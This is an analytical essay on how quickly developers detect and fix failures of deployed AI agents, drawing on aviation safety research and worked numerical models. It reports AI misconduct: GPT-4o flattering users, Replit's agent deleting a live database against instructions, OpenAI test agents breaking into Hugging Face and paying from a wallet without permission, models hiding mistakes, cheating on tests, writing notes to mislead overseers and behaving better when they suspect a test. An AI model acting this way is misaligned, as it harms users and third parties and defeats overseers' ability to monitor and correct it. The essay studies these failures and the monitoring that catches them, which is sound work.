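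Slow learning can still prevent a lot of harm if the flaw would otherwise persist for decades. The FAA projected that an unrepaired MCAS would cause about fifteen more crashes after Lion Air. One happened, and the grounding and redesign that followed presumably prevented most of the others. The response came too late for the 157 people who died in that crash, but if all fifteen aircraft had crashed on the same day, it would have come too late for everyone on board.

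## Do failures of deployed AI agents leave time for a fix?

Once an AI company decides to withdraw a misbehaving model, it can often do so within about a day, whereas Boeing needed two years to repair the 737 MAX. But the decision can come late. In 2025 and 2026, developers took hours or days to recognise failures that users could see, but two months or more to recognise some that users could not.

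### Failures in public view

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. Users complained over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The sycophantic version was therefore in general use for about four days, when some 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

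OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI acknowledged on 2 May that it had given more weight to the good results. People tend to like flattery, so the model's flattery made the trial look more successful.

Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Late on 7 July 2025, an update restored some old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. xAI switched off its replies about 16 hours after the update, then tested the instructions to find which lines were responsible. Eight weeks earlier, an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions had made it bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI then promised stricter review of such changes and round-the-clock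 monitoring, but the July failure still happened.

Both flaws took effect in every copy almost at once because they came through central updates. Neither company could learn from the first harm in time to prevent those that followed within hours, but each could limit the total harm by acting quickly. If xAI had taken four days to act, Grok could have gone on posting for six times as long.

A third case resembles that of the database agent. Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor trying it out, reported that it had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. He later recovered the data. Within days Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones. This protection does not depend on the agent's judgement, much as the hardware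 locks missing from the Therac-25 would not have depended on its software.

One visible loss had led Replit to make a change for all its customers, but that change did not protect other companies' customers. Late in 2025, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reported that it had erased an entire drive after being asked to clear one project's temporary files.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

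In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills internally when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the agents' tendency to break into computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often deployed agents do this, but it shows how long a leading developer took to respond to warnings.

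Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | First sign of agents acting outside their permissions |
| Late May | An internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
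| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage of an internal service |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI investigates the outage and rebuilds the service |
| 8 July | The unauthorised activity resumes |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, and OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
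| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and makes its role public |

OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the first harm to Hugging Face, which is as long as the developer of the database agent needs for a complete repair. It did not use that time because the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what was happening. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realize how significant the internal team's May observations were. Their repair dealt with the outage and removed one route the agents had used, but the activity resumed the day the rebuilt service came back. AECL made a similar mistake after the Hamilton overdose by changing a switch and leaving the real flaw in place.

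Much of the Hugging Face intrusion took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An operator who began investigating only once the harm had started would have had very little time to prevent the rest, so the operator had to learn from the earlier warnings, as aviation investigators learn from near misses.

OpenAI had automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The FAA, by contrast, let the MAX keep flying until there was strong evidence of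 a common cause.

### Failures found months later

The investigation turned up many more incidents. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six, including cases in which models invented data or hid their mistakes. The oldest dated from October 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later the company's list had grown to 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of these dated from May or June, and it took OpenAI months to find them and make them public.

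On 26 June, a model under test paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI found out in September. Another agent entered an Australian government health data portal in June. According to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026), OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a general government inbox. Australia's prime minister called this way of reporting unacceptable.

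| Case | First sign or harm | Developer recognises the problem | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts | 7–8 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | Less than 1 |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | About 3 |
| Australian health portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | At least 32 |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June 2026 | September 2026 | At least 67 |
| Hugging Face | 12 May 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 68 |

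The last three cases come from one company's research and testing, so they may not represent deployed agents. They were also found because OpenAI looked for them. The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic, Google and Meta to search as well, and they found similar behaviour by their own agents, so several companies learned from one failure. Seetharaman and colleagues report that outsiders found many of the OpenAI incidents before the company did.

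OpenAI expects its review of past activity to take months. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). If all of that were plain text, one person would need about 60 million years of nonstop reading to finish it. Only software can search records on this scale, and people have to tell it what to look for.

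The newest incident on OpenAI's list occurred on 6 October and was public by 16 October. OpenAI may have become faster at finding incidents, since it now monitors much more of its testing. But a list drawn up in mid-October cannot include an October incident that takes two months to find, so its newest entries will always be ones that were found quickly.

### How often do AI systems fail silently?

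*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, August 2026) covers a wider set of AI failures, with 36 incidents drawn from court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press. It classes a failure as silent if no monitoring alert went off and people discovered it only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Nineteen of the 36 were silent.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
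|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers running out of memory | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Unannounced changes in a model's behaviour | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Faulty tests or monitoring | 5 | 5 | 30 days |
| All | 36 | 19 | 3 days |

Delays like these are tolerable only when the harms are well spread out, as adding them to the database model shows. Suppose the developer learns of the first deletion after three days and then needs the usual two weeks to respond. If the hundred deletions would have come over a year, about 6 happen before the fix, and a 30-day delay raises this to about 13. If they would have come over four weeks, about 62 happen before the fix with a three-day delay, and all of them do with a 30-day delay.

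The study is a weak basis for estimating how often AI agents fail silently. With only 36 incidents, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 68% for the share that were silent, and some of the medians rest on four or five cases. Few of the incidents involve agents, and one involves the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999. The five incidents in the last category are silent by definition, because the monitoring itself failed. Without them, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent.

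Incidents that reach courts and regulators also tend to be severe, as Bajaj acknowledges. A server failure that sets off an alarm and lasts an hour rarely ends up in court, so the study may overstate the share of silent failures. It may also understate that share, because the sample cannot include failures that nobody has discovered. The contrast between the categories is probably the study's most useful finding. Ordinary monitoring checks whether a system responds and how quickly, so it detects a crashed server within hours but may never detect an agent that responds quickly but does the wrong thing.

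### Advantages over aviation

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change every copy at once. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes several measures short of a complete shutdown, including blocking certain users, limiting how often the model runs, removing one of its abilities and forbidding a risky use. On the day of the first report, the developer of the database agent could block all of its delete commands and keep the rest of the service running while looking for the cause. This would cut the response time from two weeks to a day. In the earlier model of the deletions, if they would otherwise have been spread over four weeks, the faster response lowers the total from about 51 to about 5.

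Restrictions hurt firms that have come to depend on the model, and fear of this could make a developer hesitate to impose them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on restrictions with customers in advance and help them arrange fallbacks.

Developers can also log everything an agent does and the reasoning it writes along the way. An AI company can open these logs as soon as it suspects a problem, whereas searchers took almost two years to recover the recorders from Air France Flight 447. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, catalogues agents' misbehaviour in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to avoid notice. None of the catalogued agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. However, an incident in which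 the agent successfully erased the evidence would probably never enter such a catalogue.

Finally, developers can replay a failure to test a fix. In spring 2026 OpenAI let some staff use a new model built to work alone for long periods. It acted in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, so the company paused access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), engineers turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When they recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity.

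An AI company can replay a scenario hundreds of times for little money, whereas the Farnborough engineers had to build a water tank around an airliner, and their test destroyed the cabin. But the replays are imperfect, because a model acts partly at random and the company's engineers cannot always recreate the original circumstances. If a failure does not recur, they cannot be sure that the fix prevented it.

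### Disadvantages compared with aviation

Causes are harder to find in a language model than in an aircraft. Investigators could point to the crack that brought down the first Comet, and xAI could find the lines that caused Grok's failure because the flaw was in written instructions. A misjudgement that training has left in a model's weights is much harder to locate, and developers usually have to change the training and test whether the behaviour improves. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face incident to four patterns of behaviour, including cheating on tests and persisting with impossible tasks, and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. These explanations are plausible, but none identifies a part that engineers can replace.

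A developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can download them and run a copy that the developer does not control. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The developer can publish a repaired version, but each user decides whether to install it, as airlines decided whether to modify the DC-10's cargo door. Suppose 40 of the hundred firms run downloaded copies of the database agent, and half of those 40 ignore the repair. About 24 firms then lose their data over a year, compared with 5 if the developer can repair every copy.

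Copies of an AI agent also share more triggers for failure than aircraft do. Comet airliners wore out at different times, but a change to the instructions, a new version of a tool or a particular date can affect every copy of an agent on the same day. Developers can stagger only some of these triggers.

New triggers can also appear long after release, as people connect a model to new tools. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on user requests after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes automated agents practical for the first time, and people soon use them for cyberattacks and political destabilisation. The company could have learned little about this risk from the long safe record under the lower limit.

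Downer's account of aviation suggests another difficulty. Airlines learned from designs that stayed nearly the same for decades, but AI companies replace their models within months, so much of what they learn about one model's peculiarities may soon be out of date. But OpenAI found models from two successive families writing themselves notes to disregard or mislead the people overseeing them. If the same flaws keep recurring, lessons about them will remain useful.

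### Learning between versions

Developers can use what they find in one version of a model when they train the next. Anthropic tested partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 and found signs that they were cheating on coding tasks. Adjusting the training solved part of the problem, according to Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*.

A developer can estimate how well such a fix works by giving the old and new versions of the agent the same test. If the old version uses files without permission in 40% of test scenarios and the new version does so in 4%, the fix effectiveness appears to be 0.90, which is better than the historical averages for military equipment.

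However, the new version may only have become better at recognising tests. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in one. The new version would score 4% if it suspected a test in 90% of scenarios and behaved perfectly in those, but took the rest to be real and behaved as badly in them as the old version. Customers would then be no safer than before. Records of how the new version behaves in real use would therefore be better evidence than another test.

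### Reporting deadlines

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Next Web points out that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market, so it may not cover the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives these providers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, including harm to property.

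In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives large developers 15 days to report a severe incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The Californian law covers only a narrow range of severe incidents, so a developer whose agent deleted a hundred databases would probably not have to report it under that law.

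Most of these periods are longer than the public failures lasted. Grok's posts ended after 16 hours and GPT-4o's sycophancy after about four days. A report that arrives on the fifteenth day can help other companies check their own systems, but comes too late to help stop the original failure. In aviation, the first notice can go out on the day of a crash.

A reporting deadline also does little until the developer knows about the incident. In the Australian case, a 15-day limit could have brought the September email forward by at most about 25 days. It would not have shortened the period between June and August, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Requiring developers to monitor their agents would do more to shorten that period. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, but this is its own policy.

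OpenAI also plans to disclose straightforward cases to the public within six business days and those that need a small investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. Any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosure. But the arrangement is voluntary, so the company can still choose not to disclose an incident.

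### The case for gradual feedback

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that adopting a capability takes much longer than inventing it, because firms have to reorganise their work and satisfy customers and regulators. A company will also want to see an AI system do well at less important decisions before letting it make important ones. On this view, most flaws will appear while few copies are in use and little depends on them. Replit's agent fits this pattern, since one customer's loss during a trial led to a safeguard for all customers.

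OpenAI makes a related argument for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a model in small steps and learning from each. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so some failures will appear only in use, and it is better to find them while access is limited. Its long-running model is a good example. When OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to the model. That same day, it connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. The main difference between the failures OpenAI learned from and those it missed was that it had been watching the long-running model closely.

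Anthropic proposes making such learning more dependable with an approach it calls "bumpers", after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would check a model with about half a dozen largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring it after release. When one method finds a problem, they would look for the approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. The approach relies on trial and error because Anthropic does not expect anyone to understand these models soon as well as engineers understand aircraft.

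The protection depends on the methods failing independently, as it does with an aircraft's duplicate engines. Suppose each of six methods catches 60% of seriously flawed models. If they fail independently, a flawed model gets past all six 0.4% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance that some shared weakness defeats all six, the figure rises to 1.4%.

Anthropic also warns that repeated attempts can select for models that evade the checks. Suppose that sound models always pass, flawed ones pass 0.4% of the time, and developers keep retraining until a model passes. If half of all attempts produce a flawed model, the one that finally passes has a 0.4% chance of being flawed, but if 99% do, the chance is about 28%. The checks are therefore most trustworthy when training already works fairly well. Anthropic expects the approach to weaken once models reason much better than people. Reckless agents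 should still be easier to catch than the models Anthropic worries about most, because reckless agents are not trying to evade the checks.

Gradual adoption does not prevent many failures from being triggered at once, which is a more serious problem for reckless agents. CrowdStrike's customers had adopted its software over many years, and one file still crashed 8.5 million computers in a morning. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, since they also want society to be resilient enough to withstand failures that people did not foresee. For the hundred firms, that would mean backups. But a firm has to prepare a backup before the failure, so backups are not evidence that feedback will arrive in time.

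### The case against relying on it

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that optimists are looking at the wrong cases. People will probably solve a problem if they can see it and try again, so most of the danger lies in cases where AI improves too fast for a second attempt or the problem stays hidden. Fixing only the visible problems can make matters worse, because developers may end up with a model whose remaining flaws are hidden.

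Like Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that trial and error cannot work when a failure leaves no survivors, so developers must succeed on the "first critical try" with a system intelligent enough to kill everyone. Practice on weaker systems may not help much, because methods that work on them could stop working on systems that dangerous.

Yudkowsky's argument mostly doesn't apply to the reckless agents considered here. When they fail, the developer and most customers can still respond, and many settings may be low-stakes in Christiano's sense. The argument would apply only if agents controlled something so important that one shared failure was irreversible.

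Wentworth's point about hidden problems also applies to agents that are not scheming, because their mistakes can go unnoticed too. GPT-4o's flattery pleased its testers. The cryptocurrency payment went unnoticed for more than two months even though the model had written down its doubts about whether it had permission. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a reply to OpenAI's July essay, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that events were going as members of the LessWrong forum had predicted, and that "the correct amount of alarm is not zero."

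But developers can make hidden problems easier to find. OpenAI uses AI models to review conversations in which a user's mood worsens. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models, and the reviewing models have found some problems that users apparently did not notice. The same method could reveal many unnoticed failures by agents, as long as the reviewing model does not miss the same errors as the agent.

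If the deletions were spread out over time, a developer who reviewed the database agent's logs every day would probably catch the problem after the first one or two, even if no customer complained. But the review would not help firms that all met the trigger on the same afternoon, because their data would be gone before the next review.

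## Does one large failure teach more than several small ones?

Simultaneous harms could lead to more learning than scattered ones because they attract more attention, even though they leave no time to fix the flaw between failures. If the database agent destroys a hundred firms' data in one afternoon, the developer cannot treat it as a routine support request. Newspapers report it, customers threaten to leave, and legislators ask why nobody tested for it. A hundred separate deletions over a year might never get that response. The London drug trial and the CrowdStrike crash both led to reforms that one sick volunteer or a few crashed computers might not have prompted.

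This objection claims both that a large failure gives people more information about the flaw and that it makes them more willing to act on information they could have had anyway. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018) make a similar distinction in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a review of research on organisations. They use "opportunity" for having the information and the time to analyse it, and "motivation" for being willing to act on it. They add "ability", the skill to turn a lesson into a change.

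### What a hundred deletions reveal about one flaw

The first deletion shows the developer's engineers that the agent can mistake a live database for a test copy, but not what triggers the mistake. Suppose they list twenty possible triggers. Ten concern the firm, such as the name and size of its database, and ten concern the day, such as the date or a network outage. One of the twenty is the real trigger, and each of the others has a 50% chance of being present at any other deletion. A second deletion, at a different firm on a different day, therefore rules out about half of the nineteen false candidates. After six deletions, fewer than one false candidate remains on average.

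If all hundred deletions happen on one afternoon, the firms still differ, so the engineers can quickly rule out almost every cause that varies from firm to firm. But the circumstances of the day were the same for every firm, so the engineers learn no more from the hundredth deletion than from the first about which of those circumstances mattered. They would learn more by replaying the deletion with one circumstance changed at a time, which harms nobody.

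Repetition helps show that a failure was not a freak event. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX largely because the Ethiopian Airlines crash resembled the Lion Air crash. A third crash would have added little to the case for grounding it.

A large failure also provides some information that scattered failures don't. Suppose the developer had assumed that firms meet the trigger at unrelated times. One deletion is compatible with that assumption, but a hundred in an afternoon are not, so the developer learns that a common trigger exists. It also learns whether it can restore a hundred databases at once. Both lessons could help with later flaws.

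### Airlines and the variety of causes

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) tested whether airlines learn more from varied failures than from similar ones. They used official records of 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error. They measured variety with the index −Σ *P* ln *P*, where each *P* is the share of causes in one category. An airline with four recorded causes scores 0 if they all belong to one category and 1.39 if each belongs to a different one.

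Airlines whose accidents over the previous three years had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across an airline's accidents was associated with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.1. Variety within individual accidents was associated with a smaller reduction, of about 0.9. Both estimates control for the number of earlier accidents and for differences such as the airline's size, age and profits.

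Airlines learned much less from repeated errors of one kind. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines that had made many such errors did not go on to make fewer, except in an analysis limited to accidents with a single cause.

An airline executive gave an example of how variety among failures can help. The airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without having ice removed from the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace the engine covers, and the engines lost their oil in flight. The causes seemed unrelated until the airline looked deeper and realised that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying, because the company put so much emphasis on departing on time.

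These results only loosely fit the idea that a hundred similar failures teach little more than one. The categories are much broader than a single flaw, since "pilot error" covers many different mistakes. The database deletions would also count as single-cause accidents, the one group in which repetition helped. The largest airlines, which may be the best comparison for a large AI company, did not benefit from variety.

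### The will to act

In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Early the next year foam broke off during the launch of Columbia, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. NASA suspended shuttle flights, and a major investigation produced 29 recommendations, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

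NASA already knew after Atlantis that foam could break off and cause damage. It learned from Columbia that foam could destroy a shuttle, but much of what changed was its willingness to act. This is good evidence for the objection's second claim. It also shows the danger of waiting for a disaster, because a serious response to the foam loss on Atlantis might have saved Columbia's crew.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, looked for the same pattern in more than 4,600 orbital launches from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they estimated that organisations retained 89% of what they learned from a failure after a year, but only 34% of what they learned from a success. If forgetting continued at those rates, half the knowledge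 would be gone after about six years for failures and about eight months for successes. Organisations learned little from small failures or near misses.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or another airline's, but they became safer after near misses only if the danger was obvious. Madsen still thought airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016).

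A failure can make a danger obvious without causing lasting harm. Replit's customer recovered his deleted database, but the company still announced a new protection within days. A developer might do much less about an agent that deletes a test copy without asking, even though the same behavior could destroy a live database next time.

Dahlin and colleagues describe other studies in which organisations improved more after costlier, deadlier or more widely reported accidents. Railway companies, for example, invested more in new track when an accident got more press coverage. But widely reported accidents also produce more public information about their causes, so such studies cannot fully separate the effect of better information from the effect of a stronger will to act.

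The will to act also fades. After recalling a drug, manufacturers worked for a while to prevent further recalls, then turned back to goals such as profit. Publicity can also hinder learning. Air traffic controllers' organisations learned less from near misses when the press covered them more. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the staff saw these near misses as errors they had caught, while outsiders saw them as narrowly avoided catastrophes.

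### Conflicting results

Other research gives less support to the idea that people learn more from larger failures. Haunschild and Sullivan also recorded how severe each accident was, on a scale from 1 to 4. For each extra point of average severity, airlines later had about 2.2 more accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. Severe accidents may be a sign of a badly run airline, so this does not prove that severity prevents learning. But among airlines that flew only a few types of aircraft, those with more severe accidents later had fewer accidents and incidents.

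In *All failures are not made equal*, Angeli, Meeus and Metz (2021) studied companies that recalled medical devices between 2009 and 2018. Companies learned from both serious and minor recalls, but each kind helped them prevent only more recalls of the same kind. Companies with many serious recalls failed to learn from their own minor ones. If AI developers behave similarly, repeated disasters could make them worse at responding to small warnings.

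What people learn also depends on whom they can blame. *Learning Through the Distribution of Failures Within an Organization* (Desai, 2015) covers heart bypass surgery at California hospitals from 2003 to 2010. Desai expected hospitals to learn less when a few surgeons accounted for most of the deaths. According to CU Denver Business School's *Learning from failure* (2015), more surgeons tended to leave in those cases, and hospitals tended to improve their procedures only when the deaths were spread among more surgeons.

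Desai's study concerns how failures are spread among people, not over time, but companies could make a similar mistake with AI agents. If all of a company's agents failed on one afternoon, it could easily blame the current model and replace it, as a hospital replaces a surgeon, without asking why its tests had missed the flaw. Failures scattered across several models would be harder to blame on one model.

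A study of surgeons found a different pattern from the one Madsen and Desai found for rocket launches. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013), 71 heart surgeons who performed more than 6,500 procedures learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but they did learn from other surgeons' failures. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that surgeons blame their own failures on circumstances they could not control, but blame a colleague's failures on the colleague's actions.

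Too many failures may also discourage people. A study that Carnegie Mellon University describes followed more than 300 heart surgeons at 133 California hospitals from 2003 to 2018. Their performance improved up to a point as their failures accumulated, then declined. People therefore do not always learn more from a long series of small failures than from a short one.

### Apparent learning in random data

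Some of this research may have found learning that never happened. A common method estimates how the chance of failure depends on the running totals of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried this on simulated data in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1% chance of failing, whatever had happened before. There was nothing to learn, but the method produced a statistically significant effect in most of a thousand such simulations.

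Between one failure and the next, the total of past failures stays the same while the total of past successes rises. The next failure always comes at the end of that stretch, when past successes are at their highest. Past successes therefore seem to make failure more likely, and past failures seem to make it less likely. The usual significance tests also don't work properly on running totals, so the false effect looks more certain than it should.

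Bennett and Snyder then applied the method to about 41,700 American liver transplants. The results suggested that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as in random data. They also used a method without these problems on about 111,700 transplants to test whether a death within a day of one operation changed the risk in the hospital's next one. They found no sign of learning. After such a death, the next patient was about 70% more likely to die within a day, although this estimate is imprecise.

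Bennett and Snyder list both the launch study and the study of varied airline accidents among those that use similar methods, but they do not claim to have refuted either. The airline result may be less vulnerable because Haunschild and Sullivan counted accidents over the previous three years instead of keeping a running total. However, airlines with more accidents also tended to have more varied causes (a correlation of 0.82), so the effect of variety is hard to separate from the effect of number.

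Researchers can't assign accidents to companies at random. After a bad year, a company may improve because its luck returns to normal or a regulator tightens the rules for the whole industry, and not because it learned. It may also seem to get worse because its staff start reporting more. More importantly for the objection, a "large" failure in these studies is usually one severe accident. None of the studies compares a flaw that harmed many people at once with the same flaw harming them one at a time.

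### Accidents as signals

A large accident might matter more than its death toll suggests because of what it signals about the future. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) developed this idea in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, where they criticised formulas that base an accident's societal impact on the number of deaths, *N*, raised to some power *α*. If *α* is 1, one accident with a hundred deaths is as bad as a hundred accidents with one death each. If *α* is 1.5, the single accident is ten times as bad.

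A common view was that *α* should be above 1. Slovic and colleagues replied that no function of *N* was good enough, because the consequences of an accident depend heavily on what people take it to mean. An accident that does little direct harm can have enormous effects if it leads people to expect more or worse accidents. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly, but it led to much stricter regulation of American nuclear plants.

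This only partly supports the objection. A hundred deletions in one afternoon are useful evidence that a single trigger can reach every firm. But the number of victims is a poor guide to how much a failure reveals about the underlying flaw. The first Therac-25 overdose injured one patient, yet a proper investigation could have revealed a flaw that every machine shared.

People can also react strongly to a failure and fix the wrong thing. After the first Comet loss, BOAC and the engineers acted quickly, but they guarded against fire instead of metal fatigue. More deaths in that accident would not have corrected the mistake.

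### What the reforms would have to prevent

If a large failure does lead to better reforms than small ones, the benefit has to come from cross-flaw learning, because the hundred firms have already lost their data. In the earlier model, the flaw causes about 5 deletions if the triggers are spread over a year and 100 if they all come in one afternoon. To make up for the difference, the better reforms have to prevent at least 95 more deletions than the reforms that follow small failures would.

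One large failure might teach more than several small ones. Suppose that other flaws would later delete 500 databases. If a disaster that deletes the first hundred databases at once leads to reforms that prevent 30% of those later deletions, while scattered failures lead to reforms that prevent only 5%, the disaster's reforms save 125 more databases. Fewer firms then lose their data overall than if the failures had been scattered. If other flaws would later delete only 200 databases, the disaster's reforms save just 50 more, and fewer firms lose their data when the failures are scattered.

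The objection is therefore strongest when many other flaws remain and people respond badly to small failures. But developers and regulators can improve that response without waiting for a disaster. Annex 13 already requires countries to investigate serious incidents in which nobody died. Even with 500 later deletions at stake, a similar rule for AI agents would cut the disaster's advantage from 125 databases to 50 if it raised the share of those deletions prevented after scattered failures from 5% to 20%.

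The reforms also have to last until the next flaw appears. Madsen and Desai estimated how quickly organisations forget. If the reforms lost effectiveness at that rate, they would prevent only about half as much after six years. Changes built into the product, such as Replit's separation of test and live databases, should last longer than extra care by staff.

A disaster can also damage the organisation that needs to learn from it. Dahlin and colleagues report that heavy workloads leave people with less time and motivation to analyse errors. Engineers restoring a hundred databases have little time to investigate why their tests failed. If the resulting lawsuits bankrupt the developer, its engineers may scatter and its records disappear.

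In a study that Dahlin and colleagues describe, banks learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures. The failed banks disappeared and people forgot them, whereas the survivors could explain what had gone wrong and how they had recovered. Independent investigators who publish their findings can preserve the lessons even if an AI developer closes, though not after an extinction of the kind Bostrom described.

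## How much of the extra badness does lost learning explain?

Lost learning explains none of the extra badness in the fixed-total comparison, and often most of it in the fixed-flaw comparison.

With a fixed total, all hundred firms lose their data whatever the timing, so lost learning can matter only through later flaws.

With a fixed flaw, most of the difference is the ninety-five firms that a fix would have saved.

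Four other things can also make simultaneous harms worse:

- The people who repair the damage may have too much to do, so that victims wait longer or get worse help.
- Indirect losses, such as those of the firms' customers and suppliers, can grow faster than the direct damage.
- A failed system can bring down others that depend on it, including systems without the flaw.
- The damage can pass the point where recovery is possible.

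### Dividing the difference

In this hypothetical example, a deletion does 1 unit of harm when it happens alone, and a hundred in one afternoon do 130 units in total because overload adds 30. The example leaves out the other three causes for now.

We can divide the difference in harm between the afternoon and the year by changing one thing at a time. If the hundred deletions are spread over the year but the developer fixes nothing, the overload disappears and the harm falls from 130 to 100. If the developer also fixes the flaw within two weeks, the harm falls to about 5. Lost learning therefore accounts for 95 of the 125 units of difference, and overload for 30. The table repeats this for a slower response, a worse fix and a fixed total, using the earlier model of the database agent.

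| Alternative to 100 harms at once | Cost at once | Cost over a year | Difference | Part that lost learning explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week response, complete fix | 130 | 5 | 125 | 95 (76%) |
| 26-week response, complete fix | 130 | 51 | 79 | 49 (62%) |
| Two-week response, fix prevents a fifth of later harms | 130 | 81 | 49 | 19 (39%) |
| Same total of 100 harms | 130 | 100 | 30 | 0 |

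Lost learning still explains most of the difference when the developer takes half a year to respond, because the fix protects firms for the other half. A poor fix reduces this share more than a slow one does. If the fix prevents 70% of later harms, which is the historical average for military equipment, lost learning explains about 67 of 97 units, or 69%.

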